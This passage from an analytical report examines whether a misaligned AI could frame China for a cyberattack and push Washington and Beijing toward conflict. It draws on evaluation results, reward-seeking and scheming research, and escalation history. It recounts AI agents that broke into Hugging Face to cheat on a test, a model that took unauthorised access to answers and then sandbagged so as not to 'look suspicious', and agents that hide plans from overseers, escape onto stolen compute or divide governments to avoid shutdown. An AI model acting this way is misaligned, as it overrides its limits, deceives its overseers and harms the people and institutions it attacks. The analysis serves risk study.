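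The false identities in the British case were invented people, used to influence one maintainer. If the maintainer had seen through them, suspicion would have fallen on whoever was behind the accounts, but no real person or government would have been implicated. An AI that frames China needs investigators to see through its first disguise and find a second one that points to China. No incident reported in 2026 is known to have involved anything like this.

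### If no developer had come forward

OpenAI never completely lost control of its agents. They acted on outside computers, but the models kept running on OpenAI's machines, where the company could stop them and read what they had written. They were also pursuing a task OpenAI had given them, though by means it had not intended. An agent that had copied itself to stolen computers would be much harder to deal with.

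If OpenAI had said nothing, investigators would still have had a good chance of learning the truth. Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement, and investigators could have used the server name to find a company to question. An American court could have ordered OpenAI to hand over its records, though that would probably have taken longer than the four days between the disclosure and the match. A developer that did not know what had happened would have been a bigger obstacle than one that kept quiet, and OpenAI did not know until July 20.

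If the agents had been running on stolen machines, no developer would have had transcripts of the attack, though one might still have had records of how the model got out. Hugging Face would have had only its own logs and whatever it could recover from the agents' base. The choice of targets would have been a useful hint, because the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appear to be connected with AI hacking tests and are of little use to spies or thieves. Someone might have guessed that an AI was trying to cheat, but could hardly have shown that nobody had told it to. An agent that attacked a power grid would leave no such hint, since hostile states attack power grids too.

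Schneier, a writer on computer security, suggests a third version. He writes that if the model had been Chinese and had come from a Chinese company, "this would be an international crisis". The technical attribution to China would be correct, but blaming the Chinese government could still be wrong, since it might have known no more about the test than the American government knew about OpenAI's.

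The evidence that could clear the Chinese government would be in the Chinese company's transcripts, which no American court could obtain. The company might publish them, or its government might forbid it. If the company did publish them, American officials would still have to believe that a foreign lab had attacked an American company by accident during a test. On the day OpenAI admitted its models were responsible, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports. OpenAI and the outside researchers published their findings five weeks later. A Chinese company with the same story and evidence could not count on anyone in Washington to say it had no malicious intent.

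## Could an AI system carry out the deception, and would it try?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face left some misleading traces, but they were not trying to get a government blamed. Framing a government would require abilities that those agents never had to show, and a motive that nobody found in their transcripts. A model could be capable of the deception and have no interest in it.

### What each variant requires

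Deliberate mimicry is the hardest of the three variants and can require all five of the abilities below. The AI has to keep up the imitation for weeks, because investigators will study the whole history of the intrusion, and it must hide the plan from its developer throughout.

An AI system could be mistaken for a state without intending it, and this would require little beyond breaking in and causing damage. If it fabricated intelligence to implicate a state, it would not need to imitate a hacking group over a long period, but its forgeries would have to survive analysts' checks.

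| Ability | Deliberate mimicry | Unintended misattribution | Fabricated intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled intrusion | Yes | Yes | Only to reach a trusted channel |
| Imitation | Of a hacking group, for weeks | No | Of documents, messages or voices |
| Computing power outside the developer's view | Yes, for a long campaign | No | Helpful |
| Concealment from overseers | Yes | Only until the damage is done | Yes |
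| Predicting governments | Yes, if the AI wants retaliation | No | Yes |

### Breaking into a defended network

The evidence is strongest for intrusion. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports the newest results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is the simulated network of a fictional research company. AISI had planted a weak route into an earlier practice network for models to find, but it left none in this one. A model starts on a computer connected to the network, without login credentials for the company's systems. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, stresses that the model is given only the objective of gaining administrative control of the research division.

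According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Besides applying known techniques, the Astra models formed hypotheses about the defenses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier practice networks.

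A configuration error let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to protect, which gave them a head start. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards. Automated defenses were running, but no security team was watching, so the test can't show whether a model would go unnoticed or keep its access once people responded. An AI that wants China blamed needs investigators to find its traces, but only after the power goes out, because they could stop the attack if they found them earlier.

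Despite its name, Zero Energy does not involve power companies, and breaking into an office network differs from shutting down a grid. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges that Irregular rates as hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any in the harder "Elite" category. Models may still be unable to compromise the most difficult targets, but they are improving quickly. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

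According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI says Astra refuses 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful protection against human criminals, but it is less relevant to a misaligned AI, which would attack for its own reasons without needing to be tricked.

### Keeping up a disguise for weeks

METR, whose researchers helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, measures how difficult a task an AI agent can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of completing a task from the time people need for it. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the figure describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can work by itself.

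In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the trend continues, by the summer of 2027 models will have an even chance of completing software tasks that take three weeks of full-time work, or about 120 hours.

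The time horizons are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. But a plausible systematic error in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, an error of that size would move the 120-hour mark about four months earlier or later.

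A 50% chance of success is also poor for an impostor. Suppose an AI has a 95% chance of getting through any one day without a mistake that exposes it. Its chance of lasting 30 days is 0.95^30, or about 21%. With a 99% chance each day, it would last the month about 74% of the time. These figures are invented, and investigators overlook some mistakes, but the calculation shows why a long disguise requires much more reliability than a single break-in.

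METR wouldn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because an agent could solve each one without remembering the others. Some of an impostor's work would split up this way, but staying in character would not, because what the AI does on the twentieth day has to be consistent with what it did on the second.

Real work also tends to be messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own use of AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. An intrusion against live defenders is probably more like messy real work than like METR's tasks.

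AI companies improve models largely by training them on problems whose answers a computer can check. An AI posing as a hostile state would have no such check, because the investigators it was trying to fool would not tell it whether the disguise was working. METR's newest tests suggest that models remain weaker at tasks that depend on judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing an evaluation differs greatly from imitating a hacker, but experts judge the work in both cases.

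Synthetic APTs is still the closest experiment on imitation. In it, agents following instructions partly imitated state hacking groups. It does not show whether an AI could imitate one particular group for weeks while specialists who have followed that group for years examine its work, which is the largest gap in the evidence for deliberate mimicry.

### Staying out of the developer's sight

OpenAI had transcripts of the Hugging Face attack because the models never left its machines. To avoid leaving such a record, an AI would have to copy its weights and run them on specialized chips elsewhere. AISI's test did not involve anything like that.

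Paying for the computing would be the easy part. At the hourly cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in Zero Energy, one agent could work around the clock for a month for about $8,000. That figure doesn't measure how hard it would be to get the weights out unnoticed.

An AI that stayed on its developer's machines would have to hide its plan from the people and programs checking its work. Models have already hidden things on a small scale. In one case that Anthropic documented, a version of Claude Mythos gained unauthorized access to the answers for a task, then handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This was scheming, but the model wrote down its reason where Anthropic could read it. As long as models write out their reasoning, an AI keeping a plot against China secret for weeks would have to avoid ever revealing the plot there.

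### Persuading officials

A forger has to convince people, and AI models are now very good at that. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive than ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. The experts had practiced for hours, and some could earn £1,000 bonuses.

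The AI's advantage came mostly from producing a lot of information quickly. When the AI had to write at human speed and length, experts could match it after coaching. The AI would lose much of that advantage against an analyst who has a week to study a single forged document.

Covert persuasion works far less well, at least on political opinions. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave people a chatbot that secretly argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, participants' opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about as much as a campaign advertisement changes voters' feelings about a candidate. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved opinions about ten times as far.

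Neither experiment closely resembles fabricated intelligence. A false report about a planned invasion of Taiwan has to look genuine, but it doesn't have to change anyone's values, and officials who believe it may change their plans overnight. It also has to fool only a few people, so a tiny average effect on the public doesn't rule out a successful deception. However, intelligence analysts ask where a report came from and whether other sources agree, which the participants had little reason to do. The experiments make it plausible that an AI could argue convincingly for a forgery once it had an official's attention, but they provide no evidence that the forgery would pass an intelligence agency's checks.

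### Predicting leaders

AI forecasters have nearly caught up with the best human forecasters. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by about 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the lead has shrunk to 0.26 points, too little to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. The Forecasting Research Institute reaches a similar conclusion about a different set of questions in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

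An AI planning a false flag would have to answer harder questions than those in Metaculus's spring 2026 contest, which asked, for example, how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Some questions concerned geopolitics and nuclear risks, but the headline scores combine all the topics. Metaculus also told its own bots to give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. That advice is sensible for forecasting car deliveries but could be badly wrong in the week after a blackout.

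The contests mostly test predictions of what will happen, but the AI would need to predict what would happen *if* it attacked. For example, it would need to know whether this president would retaliate when 60% sure of China's guilt, or only when 90% sure. Crises between nuclear powers are rare, so there are few past cases to learn from, and nobody can rerun one to see what a leader would have done with different evidence. Matching the best human forecasters would not be enough if they can't answer such questions reliably either. The contest results therefore don't show that an AI could predict leaders' reactions as confidently as a plan to provoke a war would require.

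### Why an AI might want its opponents divided

An AI able to carry out the deception would still need a reason to try. Almost any long-range aim gives an AI a motive to avoid being shut down, as *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* found for ideal planners, and its opponents are less likely to manage a shutdown if they are quarreling with each other. An AI that wanted to run a factory, prove theorems or protect copies of itself could therefore benefit from a quarrel between Washington and Beijing without hating anyone or caring who won.

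This reasoning applies only to an AI that cares about what happens weeks or months from now, beyond its current task. An agent that only wants to pass a test tonight, for example, gains nothing from a trade war next month. The AI must also think dividing its opponents is worth the attention an attack would attract, and it may prefer to hide in some other way.

### What current models seem to want

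The misbehavior that companies and researchers have documented looks much more like fixation on a task. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes agents that went beyond their task during a cyber test and took sustained action against real people. The agents in both cases went much too far, but they were pursuing aims that came from their assignments.

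Training may also give models an aim broader than any one task. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The model might learn to do what its developers intended, or it might learn to do whatever the grader rewards. Both aims lead to the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

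*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model is seeking reward. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies were then given coding tasks in which they had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the task. Any difference in behavior had to come from their different beliefs about what the grader rewarded and what the leadership preferred.

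The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests, sensitivity to the grader also tended to rise during training. In a separate experiment, training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

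Without the invented documents, the late version of o3 broke its promise about as often as the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing. The documents about honesty changed its behavior far more than the documents about finishing did. This may be because the model had already learned to expect a reward for finishing by any means. But o3 is old by late 2026 standards, and OpenAI does not release models without safety training, so the percentages don't show how often a current product would break a promise.

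Seeking reward is very different from wanting to turn the United States and China against each other. Højmark and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model might seek reward. It might value the grader's approval for its own sake, in which case it would have no obvious reason to divide the two countries unless doing so improved its score. Or it might seek approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself or gaining influence later. The second kind of model would be much more worrying, because it would have no reason to keep behaving well once nobody could supervise it. Their method cannot distinguish the two kinds, because both try to satisfy the grader while it is present.

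Tests for scheming have a similar weakness. They check whether a model will pursue an aim covertly when given the opportunity, but a model that recognizes the test can behave well. A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one. Højmark and colleagues show an example in which GPT-5.5 treated a choice between the grader and the user as a test and sided with the user. They also cite an earlier finding by Schoen and colleagues that training against misbehavior carried over less well to new situations when a model was more aware of its graders.

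### How narrow is the misbehavior?

The case that current misbehavior is narrow and opportunistic is fairly strong. The agents in the 2026 incidents took advantage of whatever they happened to find, and those at OpenAI rarely tried to hide from people. Newer models may also be better behaved. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI says that Astra, its most capable model at hacking, is much less inclined to bypass safety restrictions than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although this could partly be because Astra is better at recognizing tests.

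Højmark and colleagues give reasons to expect more general aims. They expect training to make reward-seeking more common, because companies are greatly expanding reinforcement learning and a model that works out what its grader rewards will score well in almost any environment. Adding more varied tasks may not prevent this, because a model that predicts the grader correctly earns the same score as an honest one, so training has nothing to penalize. Højmark and colleagues also cite experiments in which models that learned to cheat on tests later misbehaved in unrelated situations.

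This is a good argument that narrow misbehavior may not stay narrow, but it does not show that the broader aims will be long-range or political. A model could strongly pursue rewards of every sort and still have no goals for what happens after its current task ends. For now, the idea that reward-seeking would lead to plotting against governments rests on theory.

An AI might also imitate a state without any such motive, because someone told it to. Security teams already rehearse attacks by known hacking groups, and Balassone and colleagues had agents do the same. If agents with those instructions escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did, they could attack a real company in the style of a Chinese unit. The mimicry would look deliberate to investigators, but the agents need not be scheming, and the developer's logs would contain the instructions.

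### How close is each variant?

AI models could already carry out a cyberattack that is wrongly blamed on a state, even without intending to mislead anyone. They can break into defended networks for a few hundred dollars, and they have attacked a real company without anyone ordering it. Somebody could blame China for such an attack even if the model had no opinion about China. It is less certain that models could black out a region, because success against a simulated research company doesn't show that they could. But officials could also blame a state for something much smaller, such as the theft of files from a military contractor during a crisis.

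AI agents have the necessary intrusion skills and can roughly imitate a state hacking group when asked, but no evidence shows that they can keep up a convincing imitation for weeks while hiding it from their developer. An AI that wanted only a few days of confusion could use a cruder disguise and would not need to predict the president's decision. In no documented incident has a model tried even this on its own initiative.

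There is no evidence that an AI system could use fabricated intelligence to bring two governments close to war. AI can write and argue well enough to produce a persuasive false report, but it would also have to get that report into a trusted channel, past professional skeptics, and in front of leaders whose reactions it had predicted correctly. Flooding both countries with forged documents in the hope that one works would require less foresight, but it would also give analysts many more forgeries to examine, and exposing a few could make them suspicious of the rest.

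## Would a wrong accusation lead to war?

Even if an AI disguised itself perfectly as a hostile state, the disguise alone would lead only to an accusation. Officials in Washington would then decide how to respond, and officials in Beijing would decide how to respond to that. Cold War strategists studied a similar danger, in which a third country would trick the United States and the Soviet Union into fighting each other.

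### The Cold War idea of a catalytic war

*On Thermonuclear War* (1960), by the RAND strategist Herman Kahn, included catalytic war among the main ways a nuclear war might start. Kahn described two kinds of country that might want one. An ambitious country could hope to rise after the two strongest powers had wrecked each other, and a desperate country might set off a larger war because it saw no other way out of its troubles. The *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published Kobe's *A theory of catalytic war* in 1962.

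A misaligned AI could resemble either the ambitious country or the desperate one. Clymer's fictional U3 is ambitious, because it wants both armed forces worn down before it takes over. An agent whose developer is about to shut it down is closer to the desperate country, and might try a plan with poor odds.

The term "catalytic war" comes from chemistry, where a catalyst sets off a reaction and comes out unchanged. An AI running in American or Chinese data centers could not count on coming out of a war unchanged. James Johnson explains in an essay for the Modern War Institute that people mostly feared the third party would be a small or new nuclear power. Many thought such a war unlikely because a terrorist group had little chance of getting a nuclear weapon, and none ever happened.

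Johnson argues that the danger deserves renewed attention because a third party may no longer need a bomb. It could interfere with early-warning systems, or spread forged videos and satellite images while leaders had little time to check them. In one of Johnson's scenarios, a nonstate group secretly attacks two nuclear rivals at once. Each blames the other, and one strikes first because it believes a larger attack is coming. When only one country is framed, its leaders know they are innocent and may guess that someone is manipulating their accuser. Attacking both countries avoids this weakness by giving each a grievance.

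Johnson's scenarios are fictional, but hoaxes have reached nuclear powers before. In 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defense minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had them too. Israel's defense ministry said the report was false, and the exchange did not escalate.

A hoax in November 2008 went further. During the terrorist attacks on Mumbai, someone telephoned Pakistan's president, claimed to be India's foreign minister and threatened war. The Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* reported that Pakistan put its air force on high alert for about a day. The American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, then called the real minister, who denied making the threat. The episode supports Johnson's view that a third party can alarm a nuclear power with little effort during a crisis. It also shows that a trusted outsider can quickly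 clear up a simple lie, though a forged trail through a power company's network would take far longer to disprove.

### False accusations that did lead to war

Wrong beliefs about an enemy have helped start wars. In February 1898, the American battleship *Maine* blew up in Havana harbor, killing about 260 people. A Navy inquiry attributed the explosion to a mine, much of the press blamed Spain, and the two countries were at war by late April. A Navy study in 1976 concluded that a fire in a coal bunker was the more likely cause. In August 1964, American destroyers reported a North Vietnamese attack that almost certainly never took place. The president ordered air strikes the same day, and Congress authorized the use of force three days later. The American government's case for invading Iraq in 2003 relied partly on a defector's invented account of mobile biological weapons laboratories.

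In all three cases, Washington already had a serious quarrel with the accused country, which was much weaker than the United States and had no nuclear weapons. China has nuclear weapons and could do enormous damage in return. An AI that wanted a war would therefore have a better chance framing a weak country that Washington was already close to fighting. But a quarrel with a weak country protects an escaped agent less than a quarrel with China does.

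### Why cyberattacks seldom escalate

*Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019) makes the best-developed argument against escalation, giving four reasons why a government is unlikely to answer a cyberattack with something worse.

A state that wants to retaliate may have no suitable cyberattack ready. Getting into a foreign military network can take months, and the target may cut off that access at any time. Even if an attack is ready, its effects are uncertain and often modest, so it is a poor way to do a chosen amount of harm. Using it also exposes a hidden route into the network that intelligence officers may want to keep for spying. The state could respond with bombs or missiles instead, but cyberattacks usually do too little damage to justify that.

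For *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (2019), Kreps and Schneider surveyed Americans about scenarios in which an enemy attacked the United States by different means. People were less willing to support military retaliation for a cyberattack, even when they thought it was about as serious as the other attacks. Schneider had earlier reviewed crisis games that the US Naval War College ran between 2011 and 2016, and found that players rarely answered cyberattacks with force. The survey measures what the public would support, and the games measure what officials do when nothing is at stake. Neither quite tests how a president would act in a real crisis, but their results agree with each other and with the historical record.

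The United States responded to North Korea's cyberattack on Sony Pictures in 2014 with sanctions, and to Russia's hacking during the 2016 election with sanctions and the expulsion of 35 Russian officials. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes, and American forces reportedly attacked Iranian computers. Leaders can use a cyberattack as a substitute for violence, so a reprisal for the blackout might also be limited to a cyberattack.

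The Cold War is also somewhat reassuring. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) find no proxy conflict from that period that grew into a war between the great powers. They credit several safeguards: the two sides could talk to each other, leaders had hours to make decisions, local allies acted independently enough that their patrons could disown them, and each side understood what might provoke the other to use nuclear weapons. They stress that the risk was high throughout and that leaders sometimes only just contained it. They expect AI to weaken some of these safeguards by giving leaders less time to decide and filling the news with convincing fakes.

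A blackout leaves more time to respond than most of Johnson's scenarios. The president can wait days for the investigators, rather than having to respond within minutes, as a president who believes missiles are in the air must. Waiting is politically damaging, but the country can still retaliate afterward.

### What a deadly blackout would change

Almost none of the cyberattacks in this record killed anyone. If people froze to death in Boston, the past would be a weaker guide.

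Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*. They showed 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel television news reports of attacks on infrastructure. The reports described either cyberattacks or conventional terrorism, with or without deaths. Cyberattacks produced strong support for military retaliation only when they killed people, and the researchers traced the effect to anger more than to fear. This qualifies Kreps and Schneider's finding, because the public may treat cyberattacks as a lesser kind of attack only when nobody dies.

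AI could also make such attacks more common. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, agrees that cyber operations have rarely had broad, lasting effects. Attackers could not predict the results with confidence, had to work within complicated secrecy rules, and never had enough experts to carry out sophisticated attacks on a large scale. Sulmeyer expects AI agents mainly to relieve the shortage of experts, which would make cyberattacks far more useful as strategic weapons.

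If this is right, it weakens more than one of Borghard and Lonergan's reasons. An attack could do enough damage to make a missile strike seem proportionate. The victim could also have a counterattack ready much sooner, since the best AI models can usually take over a practice network within a day. A real military network would be harder to take over. AI also may not make the effects of an attack much easier to predict, so a president might order a modest reprisal and do far more harm than intended.

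Escalation would be even more likely during a crisis. Johnson points out that leaders in a crisis tend to assume the worst about a rival and are less careful about establishing who attacked. In May 2019, Israel stopped a cyberattack and then bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers. Israel and Hamas were already fighting heavily, so one more air strike changed little. If American and Chinese ships were already shooting at each other near Taiwan, American officials might bomb a Chinese hacking unit over a blackout that would have led only to sanctions a month earlier. But when Iraq was a suspect in the Solar Sunrise break-ins, which also happened during a crisis, the United States did not strike it.

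All of this assumes that people believe the accusation. Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, asked 2,025 Americans to choose responses to cyberattacks, and varied how certain the attacker's identity was. People supported retaliation less when the attribution was less certain, but they gave rivals the benefit of the doubt less often than they gave it to allies. False evidence against China would therefore not have to be as convincing as false evidence against France. Officials see better evidence than the public does and may be more cautious, but they have to answer to voters who have already made up their minds.

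The evidence suggests that a false accusation is unlikely to lead to open war when tensions are low. There is much less evidence about false accusations after a deadly attack during a military confrontation, because investigators have never blamed the wrong nuclear power for such an attack.

### War, reprisal or a breakdown of cooperation

A false accusation could lead to open war or to something less severe. The United States might carry out a limited reprisal, such as disabling some Chinese military networks, and both sides might stop there. Or the two governments might avoid violence but cut off talks, impose sanctions and refuse to help each other.

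Kempkey and colleagues estimate the risk that a smaller conflict becomes a great-power war by multiplying a series of probabilities. The same method lets us compare these outcomes, here with invented figures. Suppose there is a 60% chance that Washington blames China for the blackout. If it does, there is a 40% chance that it retaliates with force. If it retaliates, there is a 30% chance that China escalates, and if China escalates, there is a 30% chance that nobody stops the fighting. If Washington blames China but does not use force, there is a 75% chance that it cuts off cooperation anyway.

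| Outcome | What has to happen | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Open war | Washington blames China and hits back, China escalates, and nobody stops it | 2% |
| Limited reprisal | Washington blames China and hits back, but the fighting stops | 22% |
| Breakdown without violence | Washington blames China and cuts off cooperation without using force | 27% |

A war or a reprisal would normally end cooperation too, at least for a while. An AI that only needed the two governments to stop working together would then succeed 51% of the time, against 2% for an AI that needed a war. Different numbers would change the gap, but as long as fighting ends cooperation, a breakdown of cooperation is at least as likely as a war.

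The outcome the AI needs depends on its goal. U3 needs a large war. An escaped agent that wants more time to spread only needs the two governments not to help each other, and sanctions and insults could achieve that without any fighting. A limited American reprisal would do the same and might also make the mistake last longer. If China retaliated, American investigators would have a real Chinese attack to study, which would seem to confirm the false accusation.

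Reprisals could also take many forms. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney ranks the attacks China might use to stop the United States from building superintelligence, from least to most severe: cyberattacks on data centers, untraceable sabotage, assassinations of researchers, missile strikes and nuclear weapons. Delaney argues that a country would probably start with the least severe attacks, which would give both sides time to negotiate. If an AI hoped to start a war, its plan could fail at any of the intermediate steps. However, if American officials expect China to sabotage data centers, they will readily suspect China when one fails mysteriously.

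Relations between two governments can break down without leading to fighting, as they did after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999. The bombing, part of a NATO campaign against Yugoslavia, killed three Chinese journalists. Washington apologized and explained that the CIA had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military agency. Beijing did not accept the explanation and suspended military contacts and talks on arms control and human rights. Crowds attacked the American embassy in Beijing. Military contacts resumed early the next year.

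The quarrel was over intent, since nobody disputed who had dropped the bombs. A blackout caused by a Chinese company's escaped agent could lead to the same quarrel with the countries reversed. An agent that can copy itself would gain far more from eight months of suspended contacts than from the one week of confusion in RAND's exercise.

The AI's gain is limited, however, because the two governments already cooperate little. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes relations after the November summit as a fragile détente, strained by new American restrictions on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal. The AI can still prevent the sudden cooperation that an emergency might produce, like the joint effort that RAND's players wanted.

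### Hotlines and outside investigators

Governments can keep a false accusation from escalating by calling each other, sending messages through people they trust, or asking outsiders to examine the evidence.

A hotline may be least useful when a government feels most wronged, because refusing a call can be a way of showing anger. Lim and Kok (2026) recall in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after the Belgrade bombing. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the American secretary of defense, according to the Pentagon.

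A private channel avoids some of this, because neither government has to look conciliatory in public. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Robert Kennedy secretly met the Soviet ambassador and offered to remove American missiles from Turkey, which the White House did not want to do openly. Johnson suggests that a government in one of the fictional scenarios could use a back channel to assure its rival that the alarming reports were false. This works only if the rival trusts the messenger, and an AI that could imitate voices and forge documents would give officials a reason to insist on meeting in person.

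Outside investigators are slower but may be more persuasive. When an explosion sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan* in March 2010, killing 46 sailors, South Korea invited experts from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden to join the investigation. In May, the investigators concluded that a North Korean torpedo had caused the explosion. South Korea cut off most trade with the North and did not attack. The eight-week wait may have helped cool tempers. But China never endorsed the finding, and North Korea denied responsibility.

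To address that problem, *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, RAND, 2017) proposed an international body of technical experts, with no government members, to investigate major cyberattacks. Governments have not adopted the idea, and such a body would lack the intercepts and informants that governments have.

Washington and Beijing might do better to compare evidence directly, as Hugging Face and OpenAI did in July. Two governments could compare a few details, such as a server's address or a file's fingerprint, without opening their networks to each other. Each would still need people assigned to make the comparison.

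### The new channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of government in Washington.

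Talks resumed in 2026. In May, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new dialogue, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). In September, during Xi's visit to Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that Washington calls the technology "super intelligence". In a speech on November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the dialogue as a way to avoid misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

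EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It is also unclear how serious an incident must be to warrant an alert. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face harmed an American company, so Washington might not have thought it worth reporting to Beijing. But a Chinese official who knew about it would be more likely to suspect an AI the next time.

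Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that such a channel doesn't depend on trust. The two sides only have to recognize that they share a weakness, then agree on whom to contact, how to classify incidents and what to do in an emergency. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, doubted that the two sides would use the channel effectively. Lim and Kok also note that the channel has no role for private companies. This is a serious gap, because a developer will usually be the first to have evidence that its own model has escaped. Judging by OpenAI's experience, the developer may need days to recognize that evidence, and its government would then have to decide whether to tell a rival.

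Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should be involved in any major military operation (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The pledge could stop a military AI system from retaliating on its own within seconds, but it would not stop a president who believes a false accusation from ordering retaliation.

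### Would either government believe that an AI did it?

Suppose an agent belonging to a Chinese company escapes and blacks out the American Northeast, and Beijing sends a message that nobody ordered the attack. A denial alone should hardly change anyone's mind. American officials may also assume that Beijing knows what Chinese AI companies are doing. In September, three US agencies accused six of those companies of copying American models and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. In the interview about the Shenzhen agreement, Bessent talked about "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks.

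Beijing would have its own reasons to doubt Washington if an American agent attacked China. An adviser on relations with China told Lim and Kok that Chinese officials already think the United States is trying to hold their country back in AI. Researchers at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy warn that the major powers trust each other so little that one could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. Washington could at least cite the Hugging Face break-in as proof that such accidents happen, whereas China has no comparable public case.

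Some messages would be more convincing than a denial. A warning sent before the blackout would be hard to dismiss as an excuse, because a guilty government would be giving away its own attack. The same is true of a message with technical details that help the victim remove the agent from its networks. A government could also shut down the model at home, even though this would seriously harm its own company. The incident channel would be most valuable for messages like these, which the government would have to send within hours.

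The channel helps less when, as in the earlier sections, the escaped agent is American and Washington blames China. Beijing would have no model to report and no logs to share, so it could only deny responsibility and suggest that Washington check with American AI companies. American officials would probably not take Beijing's word for it, but they wouldn't need to, because they could ask the companies themselves.

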